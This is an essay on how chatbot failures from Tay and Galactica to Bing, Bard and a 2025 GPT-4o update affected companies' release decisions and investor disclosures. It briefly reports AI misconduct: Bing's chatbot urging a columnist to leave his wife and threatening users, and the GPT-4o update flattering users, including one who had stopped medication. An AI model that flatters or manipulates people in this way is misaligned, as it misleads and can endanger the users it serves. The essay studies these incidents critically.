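Failures as old as Tay seem to have had little effect on what the public thinks of AI today, but they may still influence the people who decide whether to release a product. The best evidence of this would be a manager's statement that an earlier failure was the reason for a decision. Caution alone is weaker evidence, because a company may also delay a product that is inaccurate, unsafe or bad for its existing business.

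### Caution after Tay

*To give AI the gift of gab*, a New York Times report by Metz and Collins, describes a new chatbot that Microsoft was reluctant to release in early 2018. The chatbot learned from thousands of discussions on sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Microsoft's researchers wanted large numbers of people to talk to it, which would expose its flaws and supply better data, but the company feared complaints and bad press. "We need people to forgive us when we screw up," said Bill Dolan, one of the researchers. Metz and Collins traced the company's reluctance partly to Tay.

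Alex Lebrun of Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris estimated that chatbots of this kind wrote something racist, aggressive or otherwise unwanted about once in every thousand replies. At that rate, a bot that posted as often as Tay, which sent 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, would produce six such remarks an hour even if no one provoked it. That error rate is reason enough to hesitate before releasing a chatbot, regardless of what happened with Tay.

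Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, within nine months of Tay, but Tay had a clearer effect on how the company supervised AI. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that Tay had "a great influence on how Microsoft is approaching AI". According to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, Microsoft set up an advisory ethics board, the Aether Committee, in 2017. The committee had no power to make rules, so the company added an Office of Responsible AI to write policies and review sensitive uses, such as software that decides on loans. Four years after Tay, most of the policies were still in a pilot phase.

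IT Pro also states that Tay "shattered any trust the public had placed in AI-based software", but offers no data for this.

Microsoft's 2018 warning to investors about flawed AI is weaker evidence. CRN's *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business* reported that the company had never before described AI risks in such detail in its annual report. But Microsoft didn't mention Tay in the warning, which it published more than two years after the chatbot's failure. 3DTested's *Microsoft Doesn't Want Flawed AI to Hurt its Rep* connected the warning with a more recent embarrassment, the finding that Microsoft's face recognition was much less accurate for women and people of color. Google gave investors a similar warning. Lawyers have good reason to list every plausible risk, so it is hard to infer from such a list what worries managers most.

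### Why Google held back Meena and LaMDA

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but offered no public demo, citing the difficulty of making such a model safe and free of bias. It described a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and in August 2022 began letting small groups try it in a few restricted exercises, including a conversation meant to stay on the subject of dogs.

In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, so it moved more conservatively, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Newsio (2022). He also said the technology wasn't ready for a broad release, because models that are uncertain may produce false claims, such as that elephants lay the largest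 eggs of any animal. He thought factual accuracy mattered most in search, while bias, toxicity and safety mattered most in other uses. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, added that mistakes would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers.

Outside the meeting, Google senior vice president James Manyika spoke of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", according to *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022).

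Google also had a commercial reason to wait, which its managers didn't mention. It held at least 90 percent of the search market and earned most of its money from advertising. A chatbot that answered questions directly might give people fewer reasons to look at the ads. An analyst at Morgan Stanley warned that same month that language models could take users away from Google. But as long as no other company offered such a chatbot, Google lost little by waiting.

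Google's managers said openly that fear for its reputation was one of several reasons for its caution. But Google would have had a reputation to protect even if no chatbot had ever failed, and in the published remarks neither Dean nor Pichai mentioned Tay or Galactica, which Meta had withdrawn less than a month before.

### Galactica's three days

Galactica's developers thought carefully chosen data would produce a better model than text collected indiscriminately from the internet. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83 percent of them from 48 million scientific papers. The rest included computer code, encyclopedias and databases of proteins and chemicals. In one test, the model recalled 68.2 percent of the equations, compared with 49 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3. It could also suggest a paper to cite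 at a given point in a text.

Taylor and colleagues proposed using Galactica to write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. They expected models like it to become the next "interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". They also used it to help write the abstract and conclusion of their paper.

The same paper contained good reasons not to trust the model. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the largest version chose the true answer 26 percent of the time, compared with 21 and 19 percent for two rival models. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data was not the only cause of false answers. They called a way of verifying the model's output "critical for production applications" but left it to future work.

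Meta put the model online anyway, and scientists tried it on subjects they knew. In The Conversation, a group of researchers reported that the model used the right buzzwords from their fields but got details wrong, for example by confusing related algorithms. They argued that an explanation is useless to the people who need it if only an expert can spot its mistakes. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned in tweets reprinted by Silicon Republic that such text would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect.

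Users also got antisemitic text from Galactica, although it had produced less toxic language than comparable models in its makers' tests. Those tests averaged results over 5,000 prompts, and an average does little to predict the worst reply that thousands of people can find in three days.

Meta took the Galactica demo down on November 17, 2022. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

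A year later, Galactica's makers were more self-critical. Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had probably misjudged people's expectations and should have managed the release, and had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use. Galactica's lead author, quoted in Willison (2023), said that his overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks". (A base model has learned to continue a text but has not been trained further to respond to people.) The team had assumed that four disclaimers about made-up facts would be enough. It had also hoped to learn what scientists would ask such a model, but journalists used it instead and asked about other things.

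Galactica provides the clearest evidence that a failure changed a later release. When Meta released its next language model, LLaMA, in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta had made such a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". Within about a week, someone got around the restriction by posting a link to the model on 4chan. In July, about five months after the restricted release, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research.

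### Why ChatGPT fared better

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus of OpenAI recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

Since both systems made things up, the different reactions need another explanation. The two differed in at least four ways:

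| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | A tool for writing reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes | A free "research preview" |
| Audience | Scientists | Anyone |
| Training | Base model, released without checks | Further training on human trainers' examples and rankings |
| Tone | Finished documents, with citations | Conversation |

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) said the purpose of the release was to get feedback and learn about the system's "strengths and weaknesses". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, tweeted that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. But Galactica came with disclaimers too, so warnings alone can't explain why the two systems were received differently. Galactica's warnings contradicted its advertised use, because a tool for writing scientific articles has to get the science right, while ChatGPT wasn't released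 for any such specific task.

ChatGPT and Galactica had different audiences. Many people asked ChatGPT for jokes, poems or song lyrics, which can be bad but not factually wrong. Galactica's users checked its output against their own expertise.

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write sample conversations and rank alternative replies. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to write replies that this model scored highly. Among other things, ChatGPT learned to decline some requests. A VentureBeat reporter who had been dismayed by Galactica's antisemitic output asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes and was relieved to find safeguards. But the training did not make ChatGPT reliably truthful. OpenAI admitted that this problem was hard to fix because there was "currently no source of truth" during this stage of training. Better training can explain why ChatGPT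 offended fewer people, but it doesn't explain why users forgave its false statements.

People can ask a chatbot a follow-up question and get it to admit a mistake. An encyclopedia article with references looks finished, so an error in it seems more like deception than a chatbot's error does. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by presenting the same errors in both forms.

With only two products, no one can measure how much each difference mattered. The claims made about each product and the audience it was meant for probably explain most of the tolerance for false statements, while training probably explains most of the contrast in offensive statements. Two launches in February 2023 provide a further check on these explanations.

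### Bing and Bard

Google abandoned its caution after ChatGPT succeeded. Fortune (2023) reported that by the end of January 2023, managers had made building a rival to ChatGPT a priority for one group of developers. On February 6, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day.

In a Google advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of chatbot failures, treats this as its most important case of financial loss. The error can't account for all of the loss, because investors had also just seen Microsoft's new product and a disappointing presentation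 by Google.

Bing's chatbot was more alarming. In a long conversation it told Kevin Roose, a columnist for the New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In other conversations it threatened users. Microsoft found that very long conversations could confuse the model. On February 17 it limited people to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, but it began to relax the limits within days.

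Like ChatGPT, the new Bing was conversational, open to the general public and built on an OpenAI model, but these features evidently didn't guarantee a friendly reception. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay after 16 hours. Seven years later, the company was still willing to risk a scandal and had a better way to respond to one, which was to keep the chatbot online and restrict it.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21. In an interview the next month, quoted by Murray (2023), Pichai said that no one in the field had solved the problem of made-up answers. Google released Bard anyway, so concern about accuracy can't have been the only reason it kept its chatbots from the public in December, and the main change in those three months was the competition.

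A calculation with invented numbers shows why a sensible manager might reverse a decision to wait. Suppose an early release brings a benefit of 5 and has a 20 percent chance of a scandal that costs 50. Its expected value is 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −5, so a company with no rivals should wait. If a rival has already released a similar product, waiting might cost 8 in lost customers, which is worse than the expected loss of 5 from releasing. If the rival has also made people used to errors, so that a scandal costs only 20, releasing is worth 5 − 0.2 × 20 = +1, even though the product is no safer.

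Pineau similarly said that Galactica's made-up facts would hardly have been news a year later. Microsoft and Google also had different incentives. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Because it had a small share of that market, it had much to gain from a race and little to lose, while Google was in the opposite position.

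### The argument over early release

The case for releasing a system early is that real use reveals faults that testing misses. Suppose a serious fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance. A million users having one conversation each would come across it about ten times. Users also do things that testers don't think of.

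Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the ChatGPT preview was partly an attempt to fix flaws with the public's help. ForkLog reported that OpenAI also said its experience releasing the earlier models GPT-3 and Codex, a programming model, had made ChatGPT safer.

The argument that errors are an unavoidable part of learning applies only to faults that are hard to find. Someone at Google could have checked Bard's claim about the James Webb Space Telescope in a minute, and a single hostile tester could have found Tay's repeat command. The companies should have done these simple checks before release.

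Early release also exposes users, and sometimes people who never use the product, to harm from the experiment. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, the error gives its maker useful information but harms the person accused. What developers learn also depends on who tries the product. Galactica's makers learned much more about journalists than about scientists, its intended users.

Companies can try to catch bad replies with automatic filters after release, but filters are imperfect. Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems on 68 conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved. Three widely used commercial services caught about 10 to 50 percent of them. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, caught 90 percent when the researchers gave it a list of hazards to look for. It also wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of the acceptable conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is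 bad, a filter with those error rates would flag about 84 good ones for every bad one it caught. The test may also overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, because the model drafted the acceptable versions before people edited them.

### Staged release and the GPT-4o update

Staged release is a compromise in which a company releases a system in steps, starting with small or restricted groups, to find faults before everyone has it. OpenAI popularized the term in 2019, when it published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The method works only if early users run into the fault, somebody recognizes it, and the company can still stop the release.

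An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how the second condition can fail. OpenAI finished releasing it to users on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people excessively, praising terrible business ideas and congratulating a user who said they had stopped taking medication.

OpenAI published an account of the mistake a week later. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide a release specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease.

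The trial had measured whether people liked the model, and because people like praise, flattery could improve its results. Like Microsoft's tests of the paperclip, the trial captured first impressions. User feedback had also contributed to the fault. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

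The last condition, being able to stop a release, was met. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It could do this because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. When users can download a model, each step of a staged release is permanent. Meta, for example, could not recall LLaMA once people had copied it.

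OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when other measurements looked good, and would let some users volunteer to test updates early. As Meta did with its form for LLaMA, OpenAI explicitly changed its release procedure because of a failure, but it kept releasing frequent updates.

### How often a failure hurts the company

Managers who worry about their company's reputation can cite *RealHarm* as evidence. Le Jeune and colleagues, who work for a company that tests AI systems, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 with enough of the conversation on record to analyze. The main harm to the company that deployed the AI was reputational damage in 87 percent of those cases, legal liability in about 10 percent, and financial loss in only two cases.

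A manager can't use these figures to estimate how likely a failure is to cause a scandal. Le Jeune and colleagues collected cases from news reports, social media and a public database of incidents, so nearly every case had already embarrassed someone. A chatbot's wrong answer isn't included if nobody posts it online. The researchers also judged the damage from sources such as press coverage, without measuring customers' opinions or sales. They acknowledge the bias and advise against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

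After the failure, companies made no change to the system in 69 percent of the cases, patched it in 19 percent, and shut it down in 12 percent. Withdrawals like those of Tay and Galactica were the exception, even among failures that became public.

*Whose Risks Count?*, a much larger study of what companies tell investors, also found few direct reactions. It matched 1,901 incidents with companies' filings from before and after each one. In half the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Only 23 incidents, about 1 percent, led to a revision that referred to the specific technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported just 33 incidents.

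The study found little sign that companies revise their warnings because of their own failures. Disclosure grew across many types of risk after the release of ChatGPT, and the share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. The researchers attribute this to a shock that affected all companies at once. If that shock was ChatGPT, a commercial success led companies to warn investors about AI more than any single failure did. However, the study measures disclosure, not damage to reputation, and a company may change a product without telling investors. It also relies on incident databases that overrepresent well-known, English-speaking companies, and it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.
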